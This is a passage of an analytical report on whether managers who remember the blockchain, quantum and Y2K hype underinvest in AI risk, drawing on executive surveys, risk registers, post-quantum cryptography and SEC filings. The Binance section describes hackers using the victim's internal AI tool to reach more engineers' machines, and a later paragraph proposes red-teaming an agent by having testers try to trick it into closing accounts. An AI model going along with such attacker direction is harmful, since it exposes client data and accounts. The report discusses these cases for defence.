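Fashion can also lead organizations to over-prepare. Security vendors can frighten managers with the prospect of ruin, and a firm may buy an expensive AI defence product because its rivals have one. The theory therefore implies that organizations favour visible spending, not that they spend too little overall.

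Abrahamson's theory about the adoption of techniques may not extend to risk, because it depends on managers being unable to tell which techniques work, and some harms are impossible to miss. A firm that has just lost A$10 million to an intruder knows that something failed. But most years pass without an intrusion. If an unprotected firm has a 10 percent chance of intrusion each year, it has a 59 percent chance of getting through five years unharmed, compared with 82 percent for a firm whose measures cut the yearly chance to 4 percent. Five quiet years are only about 1.4 times as likely with the measures as without them, so they are weak evidence that the measures work. This leaves plenty of room for fashion to influence what a board believes.

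If organizations follow fashion, a company should also act much as its peers do, whether or not it lost money on blockchain. This prediction could distinguish the fashion view from the others. Under Abrahamson's proposition about disappointment, the companies that lost money could even move faster.

### When copying is sensible

Critics of the fashion view can reply that copying is often a good way to learn. A mid-sized broker can't test every new technology, and its rivals may know something it doesn't. Staw and Epstein accept that when people understand a technology poorly, copying others may be a cheap way to find something useful. They could not tell from their data whether companies had followed the trend deliberately or without thinking.

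MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Manager’s Guide to IT Innovation Waves* notes that when a company adopts a technology, it signals to others that the technology may be worth having. Economists have worked out how far such signals can be trusted. Suppose that good and bad tools are equally common, and that a company's own trial of a tool gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. If two of the broker's rivals run separate trials and both buy the tool, the odds that it is good are 49 to 9, a probability of about 84 percent. If the broker's own trial then goes badly, the probability falls only to 70 percent, so the broker should still buy the tool.

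But the broker would have bought the tool whatever its own trial showed, so later companies learn nothing from its purchase. They are in the same position and will also buy. Economists call this an informational cascade. A hundred firms could end up with the tool because of two trials, and the probability that it is good would still be 84 percent. A director who feels certain after seeing a hundred buyers is wrongly counting each purchase as new evidence. Firms can also reject a useful control this way, if the first few reject it and the rest follow.

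Wang's results partly support the defenders of copying. Companies that invested in fashionable technology did better by the third year, so following the fashion seems to have led many of them to something useful, whatever their motives. Abrahamson's *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (1991) allows for this, arguing that the processes that spread efficient innovations can operate alongside those that spread inefficient ones. Wang advises companies to take technology fashions seriously, provided their leaders understand the short-term cost.

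Copying can work for AI risk because brokers face many of the same attackers and buy similar software, so a control that protects one will often protect another. But a broker can usually see only its rivals' policies and purchases, not their losses and near misses. The broker would learn more by asking five rivals what damage their AI agents had caused than by counting how many had published an AI policy. Rivals may not want to answer, but a regulator can collect such information from all of them, as APRA did when it reviewed large financial institutions in late 2025.

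## Whether managers compare AI with earlier hype and wait

The comparison with blockchain can only explain how organizations prepare if real managers, not just the broker's invented directors, often make it and act on it. The best-known evidence that managers were waiting for the hype to pass is from early 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT's release.

### What executives said in 2024

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,406 executives in 50 markets for *From Potential to Profit with GenAI* (2024) and reported that 90 percent were either waiting for generative AI to "move beyond the hype" or experimenting with it in small ways. BCG called the respondents CEOs in its press release, *Ninety Percent of CEOs Are Waiting for GenAI* (2024), though most held other posts.

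BCG's 90 percent figure combines people who were waiting with people who had already started, and BCG did not publish the split. The same survey found that 85 percent planned to spend more on AI that year. Since 90 and 85 add up to 175, at least 75 percent of the executives must have given both answers. Most of BCG's "observers" therefore planned to raise their AI budgets, though often from a low base.

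Vlad Lukic, who led BCG's technology practice, told Fox Business for *Despite the hype over generative AI* (2024) that companies lacked skilled teams and proper guardrails, and were trying to separate fact from exaggeration in vendors' plans. This explanation did not involve earlier technologies. Lukic did mention them in an email to Fortune, but to warn that moving early would matter more with AI than it had in the past. BCG sells advice on adopting AI, which makes it one of Abrahamson's fashion setters, and it wrote in its slides that waiting was not an option.

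In March 2024, the professional services firm EY surveyed 500 CIOs at American companies for *Will you set the GenAI agenda or follow the leaders?* (2024). Nearly half said they had yet to fully embrace the hype around generative AI. EY suggested four possible reasons: poor data, cybersecurity, missing skills, and earlier technologies that had not lived up to their hype, "such as the metaverse, blockchain and quantum computing". These were EY's guesses, not reasons the CIOs gave. In *The CIO position is pivotal to generative AI success*, EY's Matt Bartell made a similar remark about disappointing technologies, also without survey answers to support it.

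Few of the CIOs were avoiding generative AI, whatever they remembered of earlier hype. A quarter already had a generative AI system in production, 47 percent were running pilots, and most were giving it at least a tenth of their technology budget. Only 6 percent had no plans for generative AI, whereas 77 percent of the CIOs in Gartner's 2018 survey had no interest in blockchain or no plans for it.

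At mid-sized companies, 43 percent saw too little value to justify the hype, compared with 36 percent at larger ones. EY thought the mid-sized companies might lack the data, staff and infrastructure to benefit. This reason comes from a company's own circumstances, not from a comparison with blockchain, so Swanson and Ramiller would call it mindful.

### The change by 2026

Two years later, BCG surveyed 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives, for *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026). Companies expected to spend about 1.7 percent of revenue on AI in 2026, up from 0.8 percent in 2025. Only 6 percent planned to cut back if that spending didn't pay off within a year, while 24 percent would add staff or outside experts. BCG wrote in its press release that there were "no real AI-deniers among CEOs". The more cautious majority, about 70 percent, were confident about AI but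 invested only where they saw clear value and low risk.

The 2026 slides don't report how many executives were still waiting out the hype. BCG also surveyed 16 markets instead of 50, so the two surveys don't show exactly how much attitudes changed. Another survey, described in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *The State of AI* (2026), also suggests that leaders don't see AI as another metaverse. Almost 83 percent of them thought AI was likely to be the most transformational technology in a generation. However, these leaders run data and AI for their companies, so they have an obvious interest in the answer.

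The advisory firm Teneo surveyed more than 350 chief executives in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Most CEOs are ready to spend even more on AI in 2026*. About 68 percent planned to raise AI spending, although fewer than half of their current AI projects had earned a return. If disappointing returns on AI did not make them wait, memories of blockchain probably did not either.

Such surveys may miss some sceptics, because an executive who thinks AI is overrated has little to gain by saying so when investors and staff expect enthusiasm. When BCG asked chief executives which statement best described their feelings about investing in AI, 44 percent of those in Britain were confident that it would pay off and 26 percent felt pressed to act or risk falling behind. The other 30 percent may include doubters, but BCG's charts do not show which answers they chose.

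### Fear of missing out

The pressure those British chief executives described is often called fear of missing out, or FOMO. In an IBM survey (2025), 64 percent of chief executives acknowledged that the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Respondents also said that only 25 percent of AI projects had delivered the expected return over the previous few years. ITPro reported that PwC found 42 percent of chief executives worried about whether they were changing fast enough to keep up with technology.

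Fear of missing out on AI varies by country. In BCG's 2026 survey, 23 percent of American chief executives felt pressure to act, compared with 8 percent in Greater China and 3 percent in India, where far more were confident of a return. Half of all the chief executives surveyed believed their jobs depended on getting AI right. An executive in that position might privately think AI is as oversold as blockchain and still support buying it, because a mistake is riskier for them if other companies haven't made it too.

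Managers can compare AI with earlier hype and still not wait. Many companies that rushed into blockchain in 2017 were also afraid of being left out, so managers who rush into AI out of the same fear may be repeating the earlier pattern more closely than cautious managers are.

The pressure may have eased. In *CIOs are Experiencing FOMO-Fatigue and are Getting Real About AI* (2026), Gartner analyst Will Rice described a clear shift among clients in March 2026, with many pausing new AI ideas until current projects delivered. This is one analyst's impression, not a survey, and Gartner's clients may not be typical. But if Rice is right, these managers are waiting for a different reason from the one EY guessed at in 2024. They are judging AI by their own AI projects, which are a much better guide to the next AI project than blockchain is.

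Ryan McManus, who advises boards on AI and heads the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors, thinks companies are still moving too slowly on AI. In the Fortune column *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (2026), McManus blames a shortage of skilled people, caution, and managers protecting themselves, and does not list earlier fads as a cause. In a survey the column cites, 65 percent of public company directors named AI as the top issue on their agendas, so the slowness is not due to a lack of interest.

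The column's main example is Ford, which moved too fast. It installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras, along with automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers, and the systems fell short. Quality improved after Ford rehired experienced engineers to train the systems. A manager who had compared the claims made for these systems with those made for earlier technologies might have kept the engineers.

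McManus and Rice could both be right, because a company can buy AI tools in a hurry and then take years to use them well, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

### How risk lists classify AI

Managers might also group AI with earlier technologies in a risk register, the scored list of dangers that many companies keep. Suppose the broker's register has one line for "emerging technology", covering AI, blockchain and quantum computing. The risk manager would score AI at 5 out of 5 and the others at 1 each, but the line needs a single score. The average is 2.3, which might be too low for the board to discuss, even though AI alone would get the highest score.

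The World Economic Forum, which asks experts and leaders every year to rate global risks, used to group AI with biotechnology, geoengineering, quantum computing and the metaverse under the heading "frontier technologies". For the survey in its *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), the Forum made AI a separate risk.

Respondents have since rated the two lines very differently, which a combined line would have hidden. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), they ranked AI 5th and the remaining frontier technologies 25th among 33 risks by expected severity over ten years.

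Over two years, though, they ranked AI 30th and frontier technologies, the group it had left, 33rd, so they saw AI as scarcely more serious than that group over the period that most budgets cover. Some of their concern about AI was probably counted under other risks. They ranked misinformation 2nd and cyber insecurity 6th over the same two years, and harm from attackers who use AI could fall under either heading. People who chose the AI category might have been thinking of job losses or faulty systems instead.

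These ranks are a poor guide to the risk for one company. The Forum counts something as a global risk only if it could harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources, so an intrusion that bankrupts the broker would not qualify. Only 38 percent of respondents worked in business. Respondents also answered in August and September 2025, before the models that prompted ASIC's letter.

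The Forum separately asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies which risks most threatened their own country over the next two years. German leaders named AI most often. In Australia, frontier technologies came fourth and AI did not make the top five. Australian leaders may have worried more about quantum computing and biotechnology, or some may have counted AI as a frontier technology even though the survey listed it separately. The average country had only about 95 respondents, so a few answers could have changed the order.

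The Australian regulators ASIC and APRA have since sent letters specifically about frontier AI. Neither those letters nor the Forum's list shows how companies arrange their own risk registers, which would be better evidence of how they think about AI. An auditor could check this quickly by asking whether AI has its own line in the register, who is responsible for it, and when its score last changed.

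### Waiting to buy and waiting to prepare

Most of these surveys measure whether companies are buying AI, but the broker's two budget requests are for protection. Waiting to buy AI can reduce only the risk from a company's own use of it, and a company that delays preparing doesn't reduce any risk.

The consequences of waiting differ too. If the broker puts off buying agents for a year, it loses whatever time they would have saved but may get a better product for less money. If it puts off faster patching and better monitoring for a year, it saves A$200,000 but, at a 10 percent yearly chance of intrusion, gives up protection worth A$600,000, for an expected net loss of A$400,000.

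In BCG's 2024 survey, about 95 percent of respondents said their companies allowed AI at work, according to Fox Business, but BCG's slides show that only 50 percent had guardrails for using it. At least 45 percent therefore allowed AI without guardrails in the same months that 90 percent were supposedly waiting or experimenting, so caution about the hype did not keep these companies away from risk.

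Some firms were deliberately putting off preparation. In the same survey, 62 percent of respondents said their firms were waiting to see how AI regulation developed. That reflects uncertainty about the law, not necessarily doubt about forecasts for AI. Among companies planning to spend more than $50 million on AI, 68 percent had guardrails, compared with 50 percent overall. But there were only 122 of these companies, and they could probably afford larger compliance departments, so the difference does not show that buying AI makes a firm careful.

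IBM (2026) found that 77 percent of organizations thought AI adoption was outpacing their ability to govern it. These organizations have not dismissed AI as a fad, but they might still believe vendors' claims about productivity and dismiss warnings about its dangers as part of the sales pitch.

BCG's figures may not show that executives have become less worried about AI, because each could name only three concerns and a new one had to displace an old one. In 2026, 53 percent chose data privacy and cybersecurity, down 12 points from the year before. Concern about losing control of AI decisions or not understanding them fell by 7 points, and concern about regulation by 5. Concern about technological failure, geopolitical instability and environmental impact rose by 6, 10 and 8 points, which matches the 24 points that the other three lost. Executives may be as worried about cybersecurity as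 before but more worried about other risks.

### The study that would be needed

None of these surveys measured whether comparing AI with earlier technologies changes how much a company spends on reducing risk. They did not ask executives which past technologies they had in mind. Even if they had, it would be unclear whether the comparison affected spending, because a director who already wanted to refuse the money might mention blockchain only as an excuse, as Yudkowsky's complaint about analogies would suggest.

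An experiment could test whether past disappointment with technology causes directors to put off AI safeguards or only gives them an excuse. Researchers would give directors the same request for AI defences and controls. Half of them, chosen at random, would first describe a technology purchase that had disappointed them, and the rest would describe an ordinary one. Because the groups are random, a difference in approvals too large to be chance could be attributed to recalling the disappointment. If 50 percent of directors normally approved the request, researchers would need roughly 400 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 40 percent.

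Directors might spend imaginary money more freely than their company's, so researchers would also need records of real budgets. They could start with companies that announced blockchain projects, as Cheng and colleagues did, and identify those that later wrote the projects off. They could then match each of these with a similar company that never tried blockchain and compare how spending on AI risk changed in the two groups. Suppose security spending rose from 1.0 to 1.2 percent of revenue after 2023 in the first group and from 1.0 to 1.5 percent in the second. The difference of 0.3 percentage points would be a first estimate of how much the bad experience held back spending.

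Comparing the security budgets of companies whose blockchain projects failed with those of their peers could easily mislead. A company that lost money on blockchain might have less left for security, whatever its directors thought of AI. Companies that tried blockchain may also be keener on new technology, and might have spent more than their peers if the project had gone well. Researchers would have to interview directors or read board minutes to learn whether anyone had compared AI with blockchain. The result could even go the other way, as Abrahamson's proposition about disappointment predicts. Companies seldom publish their security budgets, so the figures would probably have to come from a regulator or an insurer.

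Lower spending would not by itself prove that comparing AI with earlier hype leaves companies underprepared. Directors who remember the hype around blockchain might turn down an overpriced AI defence product and lose nothing. To tell good refusals from bad ones, researchers would need to know what each company refused and what it later lost to intrusions, over enough years for intrusions to occur.

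## Whether a technology's hype says anything about its danger

Directors who refuse to fund AI defences because blockchain and quantum computing disappointed them assume that a technology that did little for its buyers will also do little harm. That is often right about the risk from a company's own use of a technology. A company that never used the metaverse has lost nothing from it, and has had little reason to fear what anyone else did with it. But the assumption can be wrong about the risk from others' use, because attackers may profit from a technology that did nothing for companies, and governments may keep funding a machine that few businesses want.

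### Quantum computing and encryption

Quantum computers calculate with the quantum states of very small objects, such as single atoms. For years, vendors have promised that these machines would soon help banks choose investments and chemists design drugs. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that experts still expect it to be years before anyone uses them outside research laboratories. Managers who ignored these promises have so far missed very little.

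Quantum computing's danger to encryption does not depend on how well quantum computers sell. When a client logs in to a broker's website, the client's browser and the broker's server have to agree on a secret key, although they have never communicated before. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo. RSA, the best-known method, multiplies two enormous prime numbers, and nobody has published a way to recover them from the result in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. His method would also break elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA.

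An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years an organization needs to replace its encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some data will become readable while it is still sensitive. Suppose the broker's clients need their bank and tax details to stay private for ten years, and replacing the encryption takes four. If a code-breaking machine arrives in 12 years, everything the broker sends in the last two years of the replacement will become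 readable before its ten years are up. To prevent this, the broker would have had to start two years ago.

Public-key cryptography also produces digital signatures, which can prove that a software update came from its maker. Recording old signatures doesn't help a forger, who needs a quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so an organization has longer to replace its signatures than its encryption. This may be why an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 requires organizations to protect the keys of their most important systems by 2030 but gives them until 2031 for signatures. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish the full transition.

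The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a family of methods that rely on calculations thought to be hard even for a quantum computer. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three post-quantum standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. All three run on ordinary computers, so a firm can protect itself from quantum computers without buying one.

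Few organizations had made plans to do so by 2025. ISACA, an association of technology auditors and security staff, polled its profession that year and found that 62 percent worried about quantum computers breaking today's encryption. Only 5 percent called it a high priority for the near future, and only 5 percent said their organization had a defined strategy for quantum computing. People who answer such a poll are probably more interested in the subject than most, so the true shares may be lower.

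By contrast, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Both figures can be right, because a few companies make the browsers and run the networks that carry most web traffic, and their upgrades reach all their users. The remaining work is likely to be in systems those companies can't upgrade, such as the broker's old client system and its private links to other firms.

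### Weaknesses found by AI

On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited discoveries, reported to the government by AI companies, that weakened some of the cryptography now in use, rather than the threat from quantum computers. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA added that these discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

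Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the flaws while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies said that the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and do not immediately threaten the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

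Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the algorithms. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the same methods that Shor's algorithm would break. The NSA told the operators of sensitive networks to remove several common encryption methods, but the government had never approved these for such networks, and the guidance contains no claim that anyone has broken them. Security experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

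Outsiders therefore have to judge the discovery by how informed people behave. AI companies gain attention from a story about models that can break codes. But Anthropic and OpenAI have also moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which costs money and staff time. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, so his judgment may not be fully independent.

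Whitehouse's comments on deadlines apply to managers who discount hype. Britain wants organizations to protect their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but some had treated the date as optional because quantum computers that can break encryption "may never turn up". Whitehouse rejected that defence. These organizations may still be right about the quantum industry, but they had assumed that today's encryption would be safe as long as that industry failed to deliver, and AI found a different way to attack it.

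For encryption, preparing for quantum computers and preparing for frontier AI are largely the same work. An organization that began replacing its encryption in 2024 because of quantum computers was also reducing its exposure to a weakness that nobody had announced. Prince suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards. The cryptographer Matthew Green had made a similar point in July, in a passage that Willison (2026) posted. He said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking encryption algorithms, since the world is already changing them.

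The new algorithms may have weaknesses of their own, though. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview in July to weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature method that no working system used. At the end of November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on. Anthropic said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattices the standards use. The NSA did not change its advice on those standards.

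A firm that builds the new algorithms permanently into its systems could therefore face the same expensive job again. Otto (2026) concluded in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness now means being able to swap algorithms easily, which specialists call crypto-agility. The broker could ask for this in the contract when it next replaces a system.

Encryption may still not be the broker's most pressing problem. Whitehouse does not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and thinks it will remain a matter for national security agencies. IBM figures cited by Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* attribute most data breaches to human error. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) blames official secrecy for the alarm that followed the announcement, and warns that panic is an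 expensive way to make major upgrades. A broker that replaced working systems in January because of the headlines would probably be over-preparing. It would cost much less to list where it uses RSA and elliptic curves, and to refuse to buy new equipment that can't run their replacements.

### Blockchain, ransoms and the Binance theft

Gartner's surveys showed that few ordinary companies adopted blockchain, but the technology did produce a kind of money that people can send anywhere in minutes, in payments that no bank can reverse. This made it useful for ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the American east coast, shut its pipeline for several days after such an attack and paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis traced about $1.25 billion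 in ransomware payments in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024.

Many ransomware victims had no blockchain project, and deciding against one would not have protected them. Cryptocurrency made it much easier for criminals to collect large payments from strangers abroad, though they had held files to ransom before Bitcoin existed, using prepaid vouchers and other awkward methods. A board that predicted in 2016 that blockchain would never transform its industry would probably have been right, but it could still have had to pay a ransom in bitcoin a year later.

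Thefts of cryptocurrency itself are larger but less informative for the broker, because they mostly hit companies that chose to hold it. In the biggest, on 29 October 2026, thieves moved about $6.36 billion out of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes, according to the analysis firm TRM (Associated Press, 2026, *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance*). Other companies froze around $2.5 billion of it, leaving Binance with a loss of roughly $3.8 billion (Roberts, 2026, *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*). The FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

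People disagree about how much AI contributed to the theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that AI was making hacking "so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). He later told the Oxford Union that the cryptocurrency industry suffers three or four hacks a day and that AI is helping the attackers, according to Ingham's *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (2026). Roberts found no evidence that AI agents carried out the theft, but suspected that the thieves had used AI to improve their methods because of the theft's speed and the way the money then scattered across thousands of wallets.

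Binance's own account gives AI a smaller part. The operation began in June. Hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers. On 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' machines, and nine days later they emptied the wallets. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element. He said the rest was familiar tricks, such as a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission, and that "none of it required a model."

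The public evidence favours Segal's view. Ordinary scripts can also empty wallets in 20 minutes and scatter the proceeds. TRM noted that several features matched earlier North Korean thefts, including the $1.5 billion taken from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Zhao has a motive to blame a new and powerful tool, because that makes Binance's defences look less careless. Segal's company has an interest too, because fake interviews are good for sales of its software, which looks for suspicious activity in video calls. The hackers may also have used AI in ways that left no trace, such as writing code or making the recruiter convincing, so the evidence doesn't rule out a larger role for AI.

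If Segal is right, Binance is poor evidence that AI has made large thefts possible for attackers, and better evidence that a company's own AI tools can be dangerous. The broker's agents can open client records, and someone who gets into one employee's computer might be able to direct the agents to do so. A director who is sceptical about hackers' use of AI could accept everything Segal says and still vote to limit what the agents can access.

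### The year 2000 problem

With quantum computing and blockchain, a sceptic about the business could have missed a danger. The year 2000 problem (Y2K) is the standard example of the opposite mistake, overestimating one. Many older programs stored years as two digits to save space, so from 1 January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900 and might calculate a century of interest or treat a new credit card as long expired. Much of the warning came from people who sold repairs, as many warnings about AI come from people who sell AI or protection from it. Organizations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and very little went wrong when the date changed.

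Defenders of the spending on the Year 2000 computer problem think little went wrong because engineers had fixed the faults. The United States Senate's special committee on the problem called its final report *Crisis Averted*. Programmers did find real errors, and some that they missed caused harm. A hospital laboratory's computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May 2000.

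The Australian economist John Quiggin took the other side in *The Y2K Scare* (2005). He accepted that the bug existed, but pointed to countries, small businesses and other organizations that had done little about it and came through about as well as those that had spent heavily. Quiggin concluded that much of the money had been wasted or misdirected, and thought it would have been cheaper for most systems to wait and repair whatever broke.

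A firm that made Y2K repairs would probably have had a quiet New Year whether the danger was real or a false alarm, so its lack of trouble is weak evidence for either. Suppose a director starts by giving even odds that the danger was real, and that a repaired firm had a 90 percent chance of avoiding trouble if it was real and a 99 percent chance if it was a false alarm. Learning that the firm had no trouble lowers the director's probability of a real danger only from 50 to 48 percent. The outcome at an unrepaired firm is much stronger evidence. If its chance of avoiding trouble was 30 percent under a real danger and 99 percent under a false alarm, learning that it had no trouble lowers the probability from 50 to 23 percent. Quiggin was therefore right to look at organizations that did little.

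That evidence is weaker if the unprepared benefited from other people's repairs. A small firm that did nothing often ran the same commercial software as a bank, and the supplier had already corrected it. Countries that spent less also tended to depend less on computers or to have newer ones. If the shared repairs raised an unrepaired firm's chance of a trouble-free January, given a real danger, from 30 to 80 percent, the director should lower the probability that the danger was real only to 45 percent. Many unprepared firms that relied on the same corrected software also provide little more evidence than one such firm.

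A fair comparison would count the failures, including those that surfaced months later, in two groups of organizations with similar systems and a similar dependence on them, one that made repairs and one that did not. Engineers could also test for Y2K failures more directly by copying an unrepaired program, setting its clock forward to January 2000 and seeing what failed. If the broker's predecessors had tested 100 programs this way and found that three would have stopped trading and 20 would have printed a wrong date on a letter, they could have repaired the three first and the 20 later. Records of such tests would show what the repairs prevented, which could not be learned from the calm on New Year's Day.

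The same approach works for some AI risks. The broker can have testers try to trick a copy of its agent into closing live accounts, with and without the new controls. It can't test its systems against next year's attackers, but it can pay specialists to attack them with current AI tools.

Waiting for something to break works when failures are visible and reversible, such as a misprinted date, but it works badly for encryption. Nobody tells a company that someone has read its stored data, and upgrading afterwards can't make the data secret again. Y2K also had a known date, whereas an attacker who can break RSA will probably not reveal it. Y2K is therefore a weak argument for ignoring the switch to post-quantum cryptography, but still a good argument for starting with the most important systems.

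### What three examples can support

Quantum computing and blockchain are enough to refute a firm rule that technologies which disappoint their buyers are harmless, since one clear exception would refute it. Quantum computing is the weaker example because no one is known to have suffered a loss from a quantum computer, so the case for its danger rests on Shor's proof and the judgement of security agencies. Blockchain has caused documented harm, but that harm came from the part of the technology that succeeded. Cryptocurrency attracted many investors, and criminals would not have demanded bitcoin if nobody had wanted it.

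Y2K suggests that a danger can be real even when much of the spending on it is unnecessary. Sellers' exaggeration of a danger also doesn't settle whether it exists. The useful evidence in the three cases was a mathematical proof, a record of ransom payments, and a test with the clock set forward. All of it came from examining the threat itself, and a history of the industry's sales would not have supplied it.

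The examples can't show how often commercial disappointment and danger go together. They are famous because something surprising happened, and by Kokotajlo's standard they are analogies, not a reference class. A researcher could learn more by recording, for every technology on Gartner's charts from, say, 2005 to 2015, how many companies adopted it and how much it harmed organizations that never bought it. If adoption and harm turned out to be closely related, the director's instinct about blockchain would deserve more weight than these cases suggest.

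## What organizations have done about AI risk

No survey has linked managers' memories of blockchain to their spending on AI risk, but there is some evidence of what organizations have done about the risk, whatever their reasons. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must describe their most significant risks in a Form 10-K, an annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can face lawsuits or fines if they mislead investors. These filings cover thousands of companies but give little detail. Consulting and research firms also survey executives about their policies, committees and controls. The survey questions are more useful, though the executives have some reason to give flattering answers.

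### What companies tell investors

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 Forms 10-K from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". They checked a random sample of 385 matches and found only two that had nothing to do with AI. They concentrated on the Business section, where a company describes what it does, and the Risk Factors section, where it lists what could go wrong.

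The share of companies that named AI as a risk rose from 4 percent for 2020 to about 6 percent for 2022 and 43 percent for 2024. The share that mentioned AI in the Business section only doubled over the same period, from 12 percent to about a quarter. For 2024, 26 percent of companies named AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business, and 7 percent described it as part of their business without naming it as a risk. During the blockchain boom, companies advertised blockchain to investors, but more companies now warn investors about AI than describe it as part of their business.

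A company in that 26 percent might fear attackers or competitors who use AI. It might use AI in a small way itself, or have added a paragraph on its lawyers' advice. The count can't distinguish these reasons.

Large companies name AI as a risk more often than small ones. The Conference Board, a nonprofit research and membership organization for businesses, found that the share of S&P 500 companies doing so rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 83 percent in 2025 (*In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, 2026). It counts robotics and automation as AI, as CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025) points out, so the figures may include manufacturers worried about their industrial robots. An earlier Conference Board count, of filings available by mid-August 2025, put the share at 72 percent. Most of those filings cover 2024, the year for which the Maastricht team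 found 43 percent among listed companies of all sizes.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read the 2024 filings of 50 companies closely. These were the ten largest American technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 chosen at random from those that had just named AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. Legal risks came up most, such as unclear regulation, compliance costs, and liability. Competitive risks came next, including falling behind rivals and the large investments needed to keep up. Many companies also mentioned cyberattacks or fraud by people using AI.

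None of the 50 mentioned dangerous capabilities. The researchers took that category from a list of AI risks compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it roughly means an AI system's own ability to help cause mass harm, for example by deceiving people or designing weapons. The list puts criminals who use AI to break into companies in a different category, so the omission doesn't show that companies ignored the attackers who worry the broker's head of technology. According to Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI*, American law also requires companies to disclose only risks that reasonable investors would consider important. A disaster that would hurt every company equally gives an investor little reason to sell one company's shares and buy another's. Companies also wrote these filings before models like Claude Mythos Preview could find thousands of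 software flaws.

Estimates of how many companies warn about attackers using AI vary by source. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* reports that 20 percent of S&P 500 companies named cybersecurity as an AI risk in 2025, the same share as in 2024, although the share naming any AI risk rose by 14 points over the same period. Only 40 companies wrote that AI makes attacks larger or more sophisticated. The most common concern was reputational harm, named by 38 percent. However, the Autonomy Institute, a research organization, found that one in three S&P 500 companies had expanded what they wrote about malicious use of AI in their 2025 filings, according to Stanford Law School's *Material by Design*. The two counts probably differ in how they treat passing mentions. For example, Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, warned that attackers'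 tools were becoming more sophisticated and added AI in brackets, which one researcher might count as an AI risk and another as an ordinary warning about hackers.

Much of the wording in companies' AI risk disclosures is generic. Meta, for example, told investors that it could give no assurance that AI would improve its products or benefit its business, which is true of almost any purchase. Some companies were more specific. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies admitted that neither it nor the companies it invests in can fully check how AI turns inputs into outputs. Cognizant, which provides technology services, wrote that testing new AI for security and bias takes significant investment and could reduce its profit margins. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues noticed generic language in every group of companies they studied but did not measure how common it was.

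### What executives say they have done

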